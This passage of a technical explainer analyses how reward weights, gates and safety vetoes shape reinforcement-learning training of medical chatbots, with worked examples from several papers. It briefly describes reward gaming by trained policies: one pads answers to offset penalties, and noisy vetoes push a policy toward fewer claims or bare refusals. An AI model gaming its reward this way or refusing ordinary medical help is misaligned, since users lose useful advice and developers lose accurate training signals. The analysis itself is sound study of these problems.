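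GDPO doesn't resolve a direct conflict between rewards, though. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another. Every total is 1, so the policy learns nothing under GRPO. With equal weights, the advantages are also zero under GDPO, although Liu and colleagues say they would be non-zero. The standardised scores are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 for one reward and exactly the opposite for the other, so they cancel. The policy can learn to favour one reward only if the developer weights the two differently.

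GDPO also tends to exaggerate tiny differences, as GRPO does. If the honesty scores are 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.56, the last answer gets +1.73 for honesty, compared with +0.2 on the frozen scale. For a noisy medical reward model, the frozen scale seems safer.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on a small model that had to call software tools in a set format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and 80.7% of its outputs had the correct format, compared with 76.3%. When they left the standard deviation out of GRPO, as some developers do, accuracy was 29.3% and none of the outputs had the correct format.

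#### When changing a weight does almost nothing

Liu and colleagues also found that changing a reward's weight may not change the policy's behaviour as intended. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using no more than 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was much easier than solving the problems. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Only lowering it to 0.25 clearly increased that share.

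A likely reason is that earning an easy reward raises the total reward at almost any weight, as long as it barely lowers the other rewards. For the same reason, halving the weight on format in a medical chatbot might have little effect.

In the mathematics test, GDPO reduced accuracy on AIME from 55.4% to 53.1% while almost eliminating overlong answers. When the researchers used correctness as a gate, giving the length reward only to correct answers, accuracy rose to 57.7%, but 12.3% of answers were too long.

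### Fitting weights to people's rankings

Developers can choose weights that reproduce people's judgements. If physicians prefer A to B in the example above, honesty needs a weight above 2.5. Suppose in another pair, one answer is 0.2 standard deviations more accurate, but physicians prefer the other because it has the correct format. The standardised format scores differ by 2, so honesty's weight must be below 10. Enough pairs will narrow the range. Mu and colleagues used an algorithm to fit the weights of their written rules in a similar way.

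Xu and colleagues tried four sets of weights for the items in their rubrics and counted how often each set ranked pairs of answers in the same order as human annotators:

| Weights (essential : important : extension : pitfall) | Correct to incorrect rankings |
|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | 2 : 1 |
| 2 : 1 : 1 : 2 | 3 : 1 |
| 3 : 1 : 1 : 3 | Slightly below 3 : 1 |
| 3 : 2 : 1 : 3 | Slightly above 3 : 1 |

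Doubling the weights of essential and pitfall items raised the share of correct rankings from 67% to 75%. The team adopted weights of 2:1:1:2 without explaining why, although 3:2:1:3 did slightly better. The exact ratio seems to matter less than giving essential and pitfall items more weight than the rest.

The overall share of answer pairs ranked correctly, like a benchmark average, can hide failures on rare but dangerous answers. Developers could reduce this problem by separately testing the pairs that contain such answers, or by counting each of those pairs several times.

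The test also covers only the weights inside the rubric, not how much the rubric's total should count relative to honesty, helpfulness or format.

### A weight that nothing else can outvote

Gu and colleagues use a much simpler scheme for Clinical-R1. They give accuracy such a large weight that the other rewards can't outvote it:

$$r = 10\,r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{reasoning}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{consistency}}$$

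Accuracy is 1 if the model picks the correct exam option and 0 otherwise. The reasoning reward is 1 if the answer has the required sections for analysis and conclusion, plus 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the analysis. Consistency, the share of effective tokens, can't exceed 1. A wrong answer can therefore earn at most 2 points, while a correct one earns at least 10. The developers can work out these limits without standardising the rewards because each reward has a known range.

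It might seem that a weight of 10 would make the smaller rewards irrelevant. But GRPO compares answers only with others to the same question, and they sometimes all earn the same accuracy score. Gu and colleagues sampled five answers per question. The table gives two possible groups, with full marks for consistency throughout:

| Group | Rewards | Effect of 1.5 points for reasoning on the advantage |
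|---|---|---|
| Three correct answers, two wrong | 12, 12, 10.5, 2, 2 | 0.32 |
| Five correct answers | 12, 12, 11.5, 11.5, 10.5 | 2.74 |

In the mixed group, accuracy accounts for most of the differences. When all five answers are correct, the same 1.5 points have more than eight times the effect, because GRPO divides by a much smaller standard deviation. The policy therefore gets a strong signal about its reasoning once it can answer a question reliably. It gets the same signal when all five answers are wrong, so it also learns to structure wrong answers well.

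Gu and colleagues trained on MedQA and also tested the models on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Language models counted the unsupported or fabricated claims in the answers:

| Training | Accuracy on MedMCQA | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.8% | 0.40 |
| GRPO with accuracy and basic format | 49.9% | 0.85 |
| With the reasoning and consistency rewards | 55.1% | 0.64 |
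| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, then GRPO | 48.9% | 0.81 |
| The same fine-tuning, then the added rewards | 58.1% | 0.66 |

The added rewards improved accuracy and reduced unsupported claims compared with ordinary GRPO. But every trained version made more unsupported claims than the starting model, perhaps because the trained versions wrote more detailed reasoning. The accuracy reward checks only the option chosen at the end, so multiplying it by 10 can't prevent false claims in the explanation.

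### Outcomes that no fixed weights can reach

A weighted sum can miss a good compromise whatever the weights. Suppose training could produce any of three policies:

| Policy | Honesty | Helpfulness | Sum with weights of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| R | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

None of these policies beats another on both dimensions, so all three are on the Pareto front. A developer who needed at least 0.6 on each would have to choose R. But with equal weights, P and Q both score higher than R. More weight on honesty increases P's lead over R, and more weight on helpfulness increases Q's, so no choice of weights gives R the highest score.

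Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that fixed weights can find only the parts of the front that bulge outwards. R is in a dent, so fixed weights cannot find it. The researchers argue that such dents are likely for language models, because small changes to a model's parameters can affect its scores in complicated ways.

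In principle, a developer could avoid the dent by using P for a random half of the answers and Q for the rest. The average scores would be 0.70 on both dimensions, which is better than R. But no patient would get a balanced answer, and half would get answers with an honesty score of only 0.50.

Xu and colleagues cite this argument in favour of weights that change during training. They don't measure the shape of the front for their own rewards, so it's unclear whether dents are a real problem for a medical chatbot. A simpler reason to change the weights is that the policy scores well on some rewards early in training, and optimizing those further would achieve little.

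### Forcing every reward to contribute equally

Alibaba's first scheme with changing weights tries to make each reward contribute the same amount to the total. The contribution of reward $k$ is

$$P_k = \frac{\lambda_k\,\bar r_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j\,\bar r_j}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is its current weight and $\bar r_k$ its average score in the batch. With $K$ rewards, the target is usually $1/K$ for each. After every step, the system lowers the weight of any reward above its target and raises the weight of any reward below it, in proportion to the gap.

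For example, if honesty averages 0.2 and format 0.8, and both weights are 1, honesty contributes 20% of the total and format 80%. If the system changes each weight by half the gap between that score's share and 50%, the weights become 1.15 for honesty and 0.85 for format. If the averages stayed the same, repeated updates would bring the weights to 1.6 and 0.4, and each score would contribute half the total.

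In practice, the averages don't stay the same. Xu and colleagues saw the honesty and user-feedback scores rise and fall in a sawtooth pattern. Between steps 200 and 400, the model almost stopped using images, and both scores fell sharply. They attribute the pattern to a cycle in which the policy learns format quickly, so the system shifts weight from format to medical reasoning that the policy can't yet do well. This shift amplifies noise, and the policy starts to forget the format. The system then raises format's weight again, and the cycle repeats.

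The formula probably adds to the problem, because it compares average scores while GRPO learns from score differences between answers. If every answer earns full marks for format, format contributes heavily to the average but doesn't affect what the policy learns. Reducing its weight then doesn't help, and the weight may be too low later if the policy starts making format mistakes.

Freezing the scale could also make the contributions unstable, because each reward's average is then close to zero at the start. With equal weights, if honesty averages 0.02 and format averages −0.01, their contributions are 200% and −100%. If the averages in the next batch are 0.01 and 0.02, the contributions become 33% and 67%. The system skips updates when the total reward is negative or when a weight would leave its allowed range, but neither rule prevents swings like this.

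### Weights with three factors

Xu and colleagues' preferred scheme starts with a base weight for each reward and multiplies it by three factors. These depend on how far the policy is from a target, how low its scores are, and how much the reward overlaps with others:

$$\lambda_k = \text{clip}\big(\lambda_k^{\text{base}} \times D_k \times S_k \times U_k\big)$$

$$D_k = e^{\alpha\max(0,\;T_k-\bar s_k)}, \qquad S_k = e^{\beta\max(0,\;0.5-\bar p_k)}, \qquad U_k = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k}|C_{kj}|}$$

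The difficulty factor $D_k$ is larger when the average score $\bar s_k$ is further below the developers' target $T_k$. The pessimism factor $S_k$ increases the weight when average confidence $\bar p_k$ is below 0.5. The system calculates confidence by converting each raw reward into a probability. The redundancy factor $U_k$ reduces the weight of a reward that correlates with others, where $C_{kj}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $j$. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly difficulty and pessimism count, and the clip keeps the weight within limits.

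The example below uses base weights of 1, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$. Honesty has a correlation of 0.5 with helpfulness and 0.1 with format, and helpfulness has a correlation of 0.2 with format.

| Reward | Gap to target | Average confidence | Difficulty | Pessimism | Redundancy | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.65 | 1.22 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| Helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
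| Format | 0 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Honesty gets the largest weight because it is furthest from its target and has the lowest confidence. Helpfulness gets slightly less weight than format because it overlaps more with honesty than format does, even though the policy has already mastered format.

#### Where the factors can go wrong

The difficulty factor keeps a reward's weight high while its scores are below target, whether the policy hasn't learned the skill or the scores are inaccurate. If a fact-checker rejects many true claims, honesty scores may never reach their target, and training would keep pushing the policy to match the checker's mistakes. The choice of targets also sets priorities, since a higher target for one reward gives it more weight for longer.

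The pessimism factor is meant to protect patients from rare but dangerous errors. Xu and colleagues point out that an average can hide such errors, but their formula also uses an average. Suppose a batch has 100 answers, 99 with a confidence of 0.9 and one dangerous answer with 0.01. The average is 0.89, so the factor stays at 1. The average would fall below 0.5 only if at least 45 of the 100 answers had a confidence of 0.01.

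A measure of the worst answers would respond much sooner. If five of the 100 answers were dangerous, the average confidence of the worst 5% would be 0.01. With $\beta = 2$, the factor would be about 2.7. That factor would still raise the weight for the whole batch, not just the dangerous answers.

The redundancy factor works well for duplicates. Two identical rewards have a correlation of 1, so each keeps half its weight and together they count once. But the formula treats negative correlations the same as positive ones. If honesty and users' likes had a correlation of −0.8, the system would reduce both weights by 44%, even though the two rewards would be in conflict rather than redundant. A developer might want to protect honesty in that situation.

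### The physicians' comparison

Senior physicians compared versions of the model on 100 difficult cases without knowing which version each answer came from. The cases involved rare diseases, patients with several illnesses, and ethical dilemmas. Xu and colleagues compared the equal-contribution version with both the three-factor version and a variant that had additional fine-tuning on example answers.

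| Result | Three factors | Equal contribution with fine-tuning | Equal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against equal contribution | 32 | 36 | |
| Ties | 53 | 46 | |
| Losses | 15 | 18 | |
| Severe errors | 9 | 13 | 21 |
| Mild errors | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| Total quality score | 3.31 | 3.24 | 3.04 |

If the three-factor and equal-contribution versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 15 would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The difference between 9 and 21 severe errors is also fairly convincing, since a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time if errors are independent.

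The evidence that three-factor weighting beats the fine-tuned variant is much weaker. Xu and colleagues call its advantage in severe errors decisive, but a split at least as uneven as 9 to 13 would happen by chance about half the time. The physicians didn't compare these two versions directly. Against equal contribution, the three-factor version won 17 more cases than it lost, and the fine-tuned variant won 18 more than it lost.

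A bigger weakness is that the comparison has no version with ordinary fixed weights. Equal contribution was unstable in training, so beating it doesn't show that weights need to change. Sensible fixed weights might have done just as well, and would have been easier to understand and check.

#### Removing one factor at a time

The team also removed each factor in turn and compared the training curves. Without the difficulty factor, the weights stayed low and almost flat, and the honesty score fell below zero. If the curve shows standardised scores, the policy became less accurate than before reinforcement learning.

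This is the closest the paper comes to testing fixed weights, and it is evidence against at least one nearly fixed set. But a run with a larger constant weight on honesty might not have failed. In the full three-factor run, the weights on honesty and helpfulness started above 6 and then declined, so much of the policy's early training strongly emphasized both.

Without the pessimism factor, table use became erratic and the practicality score fell late in training. This suggests that the factor stabilises some rewards, but doesn't show that it prevents dangerous advice. Counting severe errors with and without the factor would test that better.

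Without the redundancy factor, all the weights were larger, honesty improved more slowly, and the user-feedback score was lower. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overlapping rewards adding up to oversized updates. But the ratios between the weights must also have changed, because standard GRPO cancels any factor that multiplies all the rewards equally, so scaling all the weights equally would have had no effect.

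### Changing weights compared with fixed ones

Lu and colleagues compared changing weights with fixed ones, but on mathematics problems. They rewarded an eight-billion-parameter model for accuracy, short solutions and clear reasoning. One of their methods adjusts the weights using each reward's gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that reward fastest. A reward gains weight if its gradient is large and points in a similar direction to the other gradients, since improving that reward should then improve the others too.

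The weight on brevity soon fell from one-third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. Lu and colleagues report a clear advantage over fixed weights, but a fixed-weight run elsewhere in their paper does equally well:

| GRPO run | Accuracy | Average length | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing weights | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
| Fixed weights favouring brevity and clarity, same learning-rate schedule | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
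| The same fixed weights, different learning-rate schedule | 83.7% | 650 | 0.970 |

The learning rate sets how much the model changes at each step. With GRPO, using a different learning rate schedule shortened the answers as much as changing the weights did. With the other two reinforcement learning algorithms the team tried, changing the weights also produced shorter and clearer answers than fixed weights under the same schedule. Even so, the GRPO results suggest that a developer should try a better schedule before adding a complicated weighting system.

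Another of their methods uses the area of the Pareto front that the model has reached so far. If a new version of the model extends the front, the system multiplies all the rewards in the next step by a larger number. Standard GRPO should cancel this multiplier too. Yet accuracy in the GRPO runs differed from accuracy in the fixed-weight runs by −0.7 to +1.8 percentage points. If the team used the standard formula, these differences were chance, so gains of one or two points are weak evidence that a method works.

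Changing the weights also can't remove the conflict when improving a model on one goal makes it worse on another. Lu and colleagues saw only limited gains with two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, because their accuracy consistently fell as their answers got shorter.

### Combining gradients instead of scores

All these methods turn several scores into one number before updating the policy. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that even GDPO weights the goals implicitly, so conflicting goals can still interfere with each other. An alternative is to calculate a gradient for each goal and look for a model update that helps all of them.

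Suppose the gradients for honesty and helpfulness are equally long but point 127 degrees apart, so that improving one tends to worsen the other. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a small step along the weighted sum improves honesty by 0.68 units and worsens helpfulness by 0.28. Another step might improve honesty by 0.51 units and leave helpfulness almost unchanged. Many developers would prefer the second step, but following this weighted sum doesn't produce it.

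*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RACO, which calculates the weighted sum of the gradients, then searches nearby for a direction that does more for whichever goal would benefit least. A setting called $c$ limits how far the direction can move from the weighted sum. In the example above, setting $c = 0.4$, as the team did for some of its models, gives the step that leaves helpfulness almost unchanged.

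The correction can go too far and favour a goal the developer considers less important. RACO therefore caps each goal's share of the correction at the weight the developer gave it. If the search gives honesty 0.3 and helpfulness 0.7, but the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the shares become 0.3 and 0.2, which shifts the corrected direction back towards honesty.

RACO builds on Direct Preference Optimization, so it needs no separate reward model. In one test, the team trained models to write summaries that were both good and short. In 60% of the summary pairs, people preferred the longer one, so the two goals conflicted. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, RACO improved an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on both goals, while two rival methods improved only quality.

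The results for helpfulness and harmlessness were less consistent. The team weighted the two objectives equally and compared RACO with two rival methods on each of four models, using GPT-5.1 as the judge. RACO's win rate ranged from 47% to 71% and was below 50% in three of the eight comparisons.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, adjust the gradients in another way. They divide each gradient by its own length, which prevents a goal from having more influence just because its numbers are larger or smaller. They then search for a direction that improves every goal. The method, GAPO, therefore fixes the scale of the gradients instead of the scale of the scores. The table shows results for a general chatbot with seven billion parameters:

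| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Search for a shared direction, without rescaling | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 |

Training on one goal alone made the other much worse. GAPO improved both, though it didn't reach the best score on either. Most of the improvement over the starting model came from searching for a shared direction, and rescaling the gradients mainly improved harmlessness further.

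None of these gradient experiments used a medical chatbot. Applying the methods to QuarkMed would also take more memory, because each reward would need its own gradient across 32 billion parameters. GAPO saves memory by using only the last layer's gradients, which may not represent the rest of the model well.

Gradients can help only until the model reaches the Pareto front, where no change would improve every goal. Chen and colleagues prove that training on the ordinary weighted sum could also stop at any point where RACO settles. RACO may take a better route to that point, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give honesty relative to helpfulness.

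## When should a criterion be a gate rather than a weight?

In a weighted sum, a good score on one dimension can make up for a bad score on another. A gate prevents this by cancelling or capping the reward of any answer that fails its criterion.

Suppose a user who takes warfarin asks what to take for back pain, and the policy writes three answers. Answer A gives detailed advice on taking ibuprofen and barely mentions the risk of bleeding. B explains that risk and suggests asking a pharmacist about paracetamol. C refuses to discuss medicines.

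| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The weighted sum ranks A, the dangerous answer, highest. B ranks highest if we require a safety score of at least 0.5 and then take the most helpful answer, or if we multiply the two scores. The refusal ranks highest under strict ordering, which ranks answers by safety and uses helpfulness only to break ties.

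### What each rule assumes

In a weighted sum, a gain in one dimension can offset a loss in another at a fixed rate. With these weights, a point of safety counts as much as a quarter of a point of helpfulness, so A's extra 0.3 in helpfulness more than offsets its loss of 0.7 in safety. B wins if safety's weight is between 0.3 and about 0.85, and C wins if it is higher. Suitable weights therefore exist for this example, but the developer needs one set that works for every question.

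When safety is a gate, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a score below the threshold, and extra safety above it adds no reward. With a threshold of 0.5, an answer that scores 0.49 gets nothing and one that scores 0.51 passes in full, even if the difference is only noise in the scorer.

When scores are multiplied, halving one cancels the benefit of doubling the other. An answer with a safety score of 0.2 would need a helpfulness score above 2.7 to beat B, but the scale ends at 1. High helpfulness can still make up for a middling safety score, though. An answer with perfect helpfulness and a safety score of 0.55 would beat B by 0.55 to 0.54. Multiplying also makes sense only for scores with a true zero. Bradley–Terry scores can be negative, so two low scores such as −2 and −3 would give a high product of 6.

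Under strict ordering, no gain in helpfulness can justify even the smallest loss of safety. If safety is a finely graded score, two answers almost never tie, so helpfulness almost never affects the ranking. The rule is more practical if safety is a count of specific violations. B and C might both have none, and then B ranks higher because it is more helpful.

### ProMedical's safety veto

ProMedical, which Geng and colleagues presented at a leading computational linguistics conference in July 2026, counts violations this way. They started with about 824,000 items from open medical datasets, removed near-duplicates and questions of unsuitable difficulty, and had three language models answer the remaining 51,990.

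Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a separate rubric for each question, using standards that physicians set. The physicians corrected the rubrics in batches of 500, and the corrected rubrics served as examples for the next batch. By the end, 96.4% passed expert review. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each answer met each rubric item, and its judgments matched the experts' 93.2% of the time.

A rubric has three parts. Proficiency covers accuracy, completeness and similar basics, with weights that add up to 1. Excellence gives bonuses for qualities such as empathy. Safety lists serious violations, such as dangerous advice or a false claim to be a doctor.

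When comparing two answers, the system prefers the one with fewer violations. If they tie, it prefers the more proficient answer, and bonuses settle any remaining tie. In one published example, a couple who had lost a pregnancy wanted help reading a new test report. One answer was especially warm but claimed "15+ years" of experience with such reports. The system rejected it in favour of an answer that made no such claim.

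#### The rule used in training

Because GRPO needs numbers and not just an order, Geng and colleagues use this reward:

$$r = \text{clip}\big(S_1 + \alpha S_2,\; 0,\; 1+\beta\big) - \lambda S_3, \qquad \lambda \ge 1+\beta$$

$S_1$ is the proficiency score, $S_2$ the number of bonuses and $S_3$ the number of violations. The clip caps the positive part at $1+\beta$, where the margin $\beta$ leaves room for bonuses when proficiency is already perfect. Since one violation subtracts at least $1+\beta$, nothing else in the answer can outweigh it.

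Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\beta$ is 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 1.2:

| Answer | Proficiency | Bonuses | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent, but claims to be a doctor | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Mediocre and safe | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excellent, with two violations | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | −1.3 |

This weight is so large that it works like a gate, much like Clinical-R1's weight of 10 on accuracy. But at the smallest permitted $\lambda$, a perfect answer with one violation ties with a bare refusal, so a developer who wants that answer to always score below the refusal needs a slightly larger $\lambda$.

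The reward also departs from the strict order at the lower priorities, because the formula adds bonuses to the proficiency score instead of using them only to break ties. Most proficiency items have weights between 0.02 and 0.05, so a bonus worth 0.1 can outweigh two or more of them. Training can therefore favour an answer that the preference labels rank lower.

Two other details could mislead anyone who copies the method. The printed definition of $S_3$ adds one for every safety item that an answer doesn't satisfy. But under the judge's instructions, an answer satisfies a safety item by committing the error it describes. Together, they would count the errors an answer avoided and penalise the safest answers most. One worked example also gives a violating answer a reward of minus infinity, which would make GRPO's group average meaningless.

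#### Does the veto work?

Geng and colleagues compared versions of their reward model on 795 test questions that physicians had labelled:

| Version | Pairwise accuracy | Proficiency | Excellence | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 88.50% | 90.85% | 92.80% | 90.26% |
| One overall score, without the criteria | 83.15% | 84.62% | 86.10% | 81.33% |
| No safety examples in training | 84.30% | 89.80% | 91.50% | 79.20% |
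| Soft penalty in place of the veto | 86.95% | 91.10% | 93.05% | 82.65% |

Giving the reward model the written criteria improved every score. Replacing the veto with a soft penalty lowered safety by 7.6 percentage points and raised the other two dimensions by only 0.25 each. Under the soft penalty, the policy also wrote very long answers, apparently because the extra points offset the penalties for its violations.

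ProMedical's training reward also subtracts a fixed amount per violation, so this comparison is probably between a large penalty and a smaller one. The paper doesn't give the size of either. The result supports making a safety penalty too large for other scores to offset, but it doesn't show that a true gate works better than a large weight.

Some of the figures also seem to be in the wrong columns. In the main results, 88.50% is the full model's safety score for judging single answers, and 90.26% is its accuracy at comparing proficiency. The table for the trained chatbot repeats the reward model's 90.85%, 92.80% and 90.26%, although a chatbot and the model that scores it are unlikely to match to two decimal places on three measures.

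The headline results have a similar problem. Geng and colleagues report that training the chatbot improved overall accuracy by 22.3% and safety compliance by 21.7%. In their main table, the reward model scores 86.55% overall and 87.39% on safety, compared with 64.30% and 65.64% for the untrained base model used as a judge. These differences of 22.25 and 21.75 percentage points almost exactly match the reported gains, which therefore appear to measure how much better the reward model judges answers rather than how much safer the chatbot became.

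For the chatbot itself, the most relevant comparison is with a version trained on a single blended score. That version scored 81.50% on safety, against 90.26% for the one trained on separate criteria, and 0.35 points higher on proficiency. A veto should produce this pattern, but the 90.26% is one of the figures repeated from the reward model.

### Alibaba's circuit breaker

Xu and colleagues call the correctness rubric in their newer medical model a circuit breaker, after the device that cuts off an electrical current completely. The rubric includes two checks. One looks for contradictions, such as an answer that recommends a medicine and later lists it as unsuitable for the patient. The other compares the answer with a growing list of known errors, collected from the model's earlier answers and from retrieval mistakes.

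According to Xu and colleagues, a failed check triggers penalties that reduce the final score, rather than cancelling the reward as the name suggests. They don't give the size of the penalties, so nobody outside the company can tell how much good content would offset a dangerous error.

Their published rubric for a question on cancer screening shows how small a penalty can be. An answer can earn up to 33 points. It loses 2 points for claiming that a single test can detect many cancers, although according to the rubric this could delay necessary scans, and it gains 2 for clear organisation and readable formatting. An answer that makes all three listed errors loses 5 points, which it can regain by naming the right tests for four common cancers.

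However, a true breaker might do worse if it depended on the same checks, since Alibaba's rubrics did no better than chance on contradictions. The list of known errors is more promising because recognising a specific false statement is easier than deciding whether an arbitrary claim is true, though the list can't catch unrecorded errors.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The right size for a penalty is hard to choose in advance, so some researchers adjust it during training. The best-known early example is *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Josef Dai, Xuehai Pan and colleagues at Peking University. Annotators compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The team then trained a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a cost model on the harmlessness labels.

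The annotators also marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The cost model uses these labels to place zero at the boundary, so that a positive cost means harmful and a negative cost means harmless. This gives the scores the fixed zero that ordinary Bradley–Terry scores lack. Training then looks for the most helpful policy whose average cost stays below a limit:

$$\max_\theta\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[\,J_R(\theta) - \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\,\big]$$

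Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $J_R$ is its average reward, and $J_C$ is the amount by which its average cost exceeds the limit. The multiplier $\lambda$ grows while the policy is over the limit, which penalizes harm more heavily, and shrinks once the policy is under it, which gives helpfulness more weight. In a simple version, $\lambda$ might start at 1 and change by half of $J_C$ at each step. If the policy is over the limit by 0.4, $\lambda$ rises to 1.2, and if it is then under by 0.2, $\lambda$ falls to 1.1.

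Alibaba's method also adjusts its weights according to the policy's progress, but it pushes several rewards towards targets at once. Safe RLHF sets one explicit limit, which a developer can discuss with physicians more easily than a weight.

However, the limit applies to the average, which can hide a rare but extremely dangerous answer, as with Alibaba's changing weights. A medical chatbot's developer could set a separate limit on the share of answers with severe errors, but would need a judge that could detect those errors.

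### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI's earlier method, described in the section on content rules, added the scores for its written rules to a helpfulness score. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), its researchers multiply the two instead:

$$r = h \times s$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A clear violation brings the safety score $s$ to zero and cancels the reward, so safety acts as a gate. A smaller safety problem reduces the reward in proportion, so safety trades off against helpfulness. Among equally safe answers, the more helpful one scores higher.

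The definition of helpfulness matters just as much. If $h$ measured only whether the chatbot did what the user asked, even a justified refusal would score close to zero. OpenAI also gives credit for indirect help, such as explaining the refusal and offering a safe alternative. If someone asks how much warfarin would be fatal, a good answer leaves out the dose but responds to the person's distress and says where to get help immediately. It might score 0.7 for helpfulness, while "I can't help with that" might score 0.05.

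Multiplying the scores works poorly for ordinary medical advice, where few answers are clearly forbidden. An answer that covers everything except one important warning might get a safety score of 0.55 and still beat a safer, less detailed one, as in the earlier example. To prevent this, a developer would have to give answers that omit the warning a safety score close to zero, which would in effect make the warning a gate.

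### What happens when the judge is wrong?

Each mistake by the judge does more harm when a criterion is a gate rather than a weight. At the error rates given earlier for Alibaba's claim judge, a gate would miss about two-thirds of false claims, and about 44% of the claims it rejected would be true.

The effect on whole answers is worse, because each claim is another chance for a mistaken veto. The judge wrongly rejects 8.44% of true claims. If its mistakes are independent and one rejected claim cancels the reward, the gate would treat answers as follows:

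| Answer | Chance of a veto |
|---|---|
| Refusal with no medical claims | 0% |
| Two claims, both true | 16% |
| Ten claims, all true | 59% |
| Ten claims, one of them false | 70% |
| Twenty claims, all true | 83% |

An answer with ten true claims is almost as likely to lose its reward as one that contains an error. Because the reward depends much more on the number of claims than on their accuracy, the policy would mainly learn to make fewer claims.

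If the veto required three rejected claims, it would mistakenly fail the ten-claim answer only about 5% of the time. But it would also fail the answer with one false claim only about 8% of the time, even though that claim might put someone in hospital.

A gate's precision also falls as the policy improves. Alibaba's published rates imply that about 24% of the claims in its test were false. If training reduced that share to 5% and the judge stayed the same, only about 18% of the judge's rejections would be correct, and the gate would mostly penalise sound medical advice.

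Xu and colleagues use a pessimism factor, one of three that set their changing weights, to give a low-scoring reward more weight. They say this addresses the judge's failure to find errors, but it can't reveal an error the judge has missed, and it magnifies the judge's mistaken rejections.

#### A more accurate veto

ProMedical's reward model does much better on its own benchmark:

| Model | Vetoes that were correct | Violations found |
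|---|---|---|
| ProMedical's reward model | 91.50% | 86.80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.50% | 76.28% |
| GPT-5 | 79.24% | 73.85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.50% | 60.25% |
| A three-billion-parameter medical verifier | 55.30% | 50.80% |

About one in twelve of its vetoes rejects an acceptable answer, and it misses about one violation in eight. Its task is easier than that of Alibaba's judge, because the rubric specifies which violations to look for in each answer. It also has an advantage over the other models in the table, because the same procedure produced its training data and the test. The benchmark has only 230 safety comparison pairs, so the results may not hold for rarer kinds of violation.

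#### When the rule itself is wrong

A judge can also apply a bad rule correctly. In another of ProMedical's examples, a user wrote "If you are a doctor, please answer" and asked about an 83-year-old aunt with liver cancer. One answer said it came from an AI, not a doctor, then gave sympathetic and useful advice. The first version of the rubric vetoed it for not taking on the role of a doctor.

The physicians caught the mistake and reversed the rule, so that a chatbot can adopt a professional tone but can't claim to be a physician. If they had missed it, the heaviest penalty in the system would have pushed the policy towards impersonating doctors, whereas the same rule with a small weight would have done less damage.

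About 64% of GPT-4.1's mistakes before correction were acceptable answers marked as violations, which is another reason to review vetoes. By Geng and colleagues' own definition of the error, the judge was too strict, although they interpret the result as leniency.

### Too many failures, or too few

A gate that sets the reward to zero can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If 90% of the policy's answers break a rule, every answer in a group of eight will score zero 43% of the time. Subtracting a penalty for each violation, as ProMedical does, partly avoids this problem, because an answer with one violation still scores higher than an equally useful one with three.

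The opposite problem arises when a violation almost never occurs. Geng and colleagues trained their policy on 10,000 questions with eight answers each. If one answer in 1,000 broke a particular rule, one pass through the questions would produce only about 80 violations, and more than 99% of groups would have none. A larger penalty wouldn't help, since GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. The developer would need more questions that tend to elicit violations of the rule.

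When a violation occurs, a large penalty can shrink the differences in advantage between the other answers in the group. Suppose seven acceptable answers score from 0.60 to 0.90 in steps of 0.05, and an eighth would also score 0.90 but loses 1.2 for a violation. The advantages of the best and worst acceptable answers then differ by 0.83, compared with 2.8 without the penalty. The policy learns to avoid the violation but gets a much weaker signal about what makes a good answer.

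A mistaken veto lowers the advantage of one of the two best answers in the group from +1.24 to −2.55, so training makes the model less likely to give that answer.

### Refusal as the easy way through

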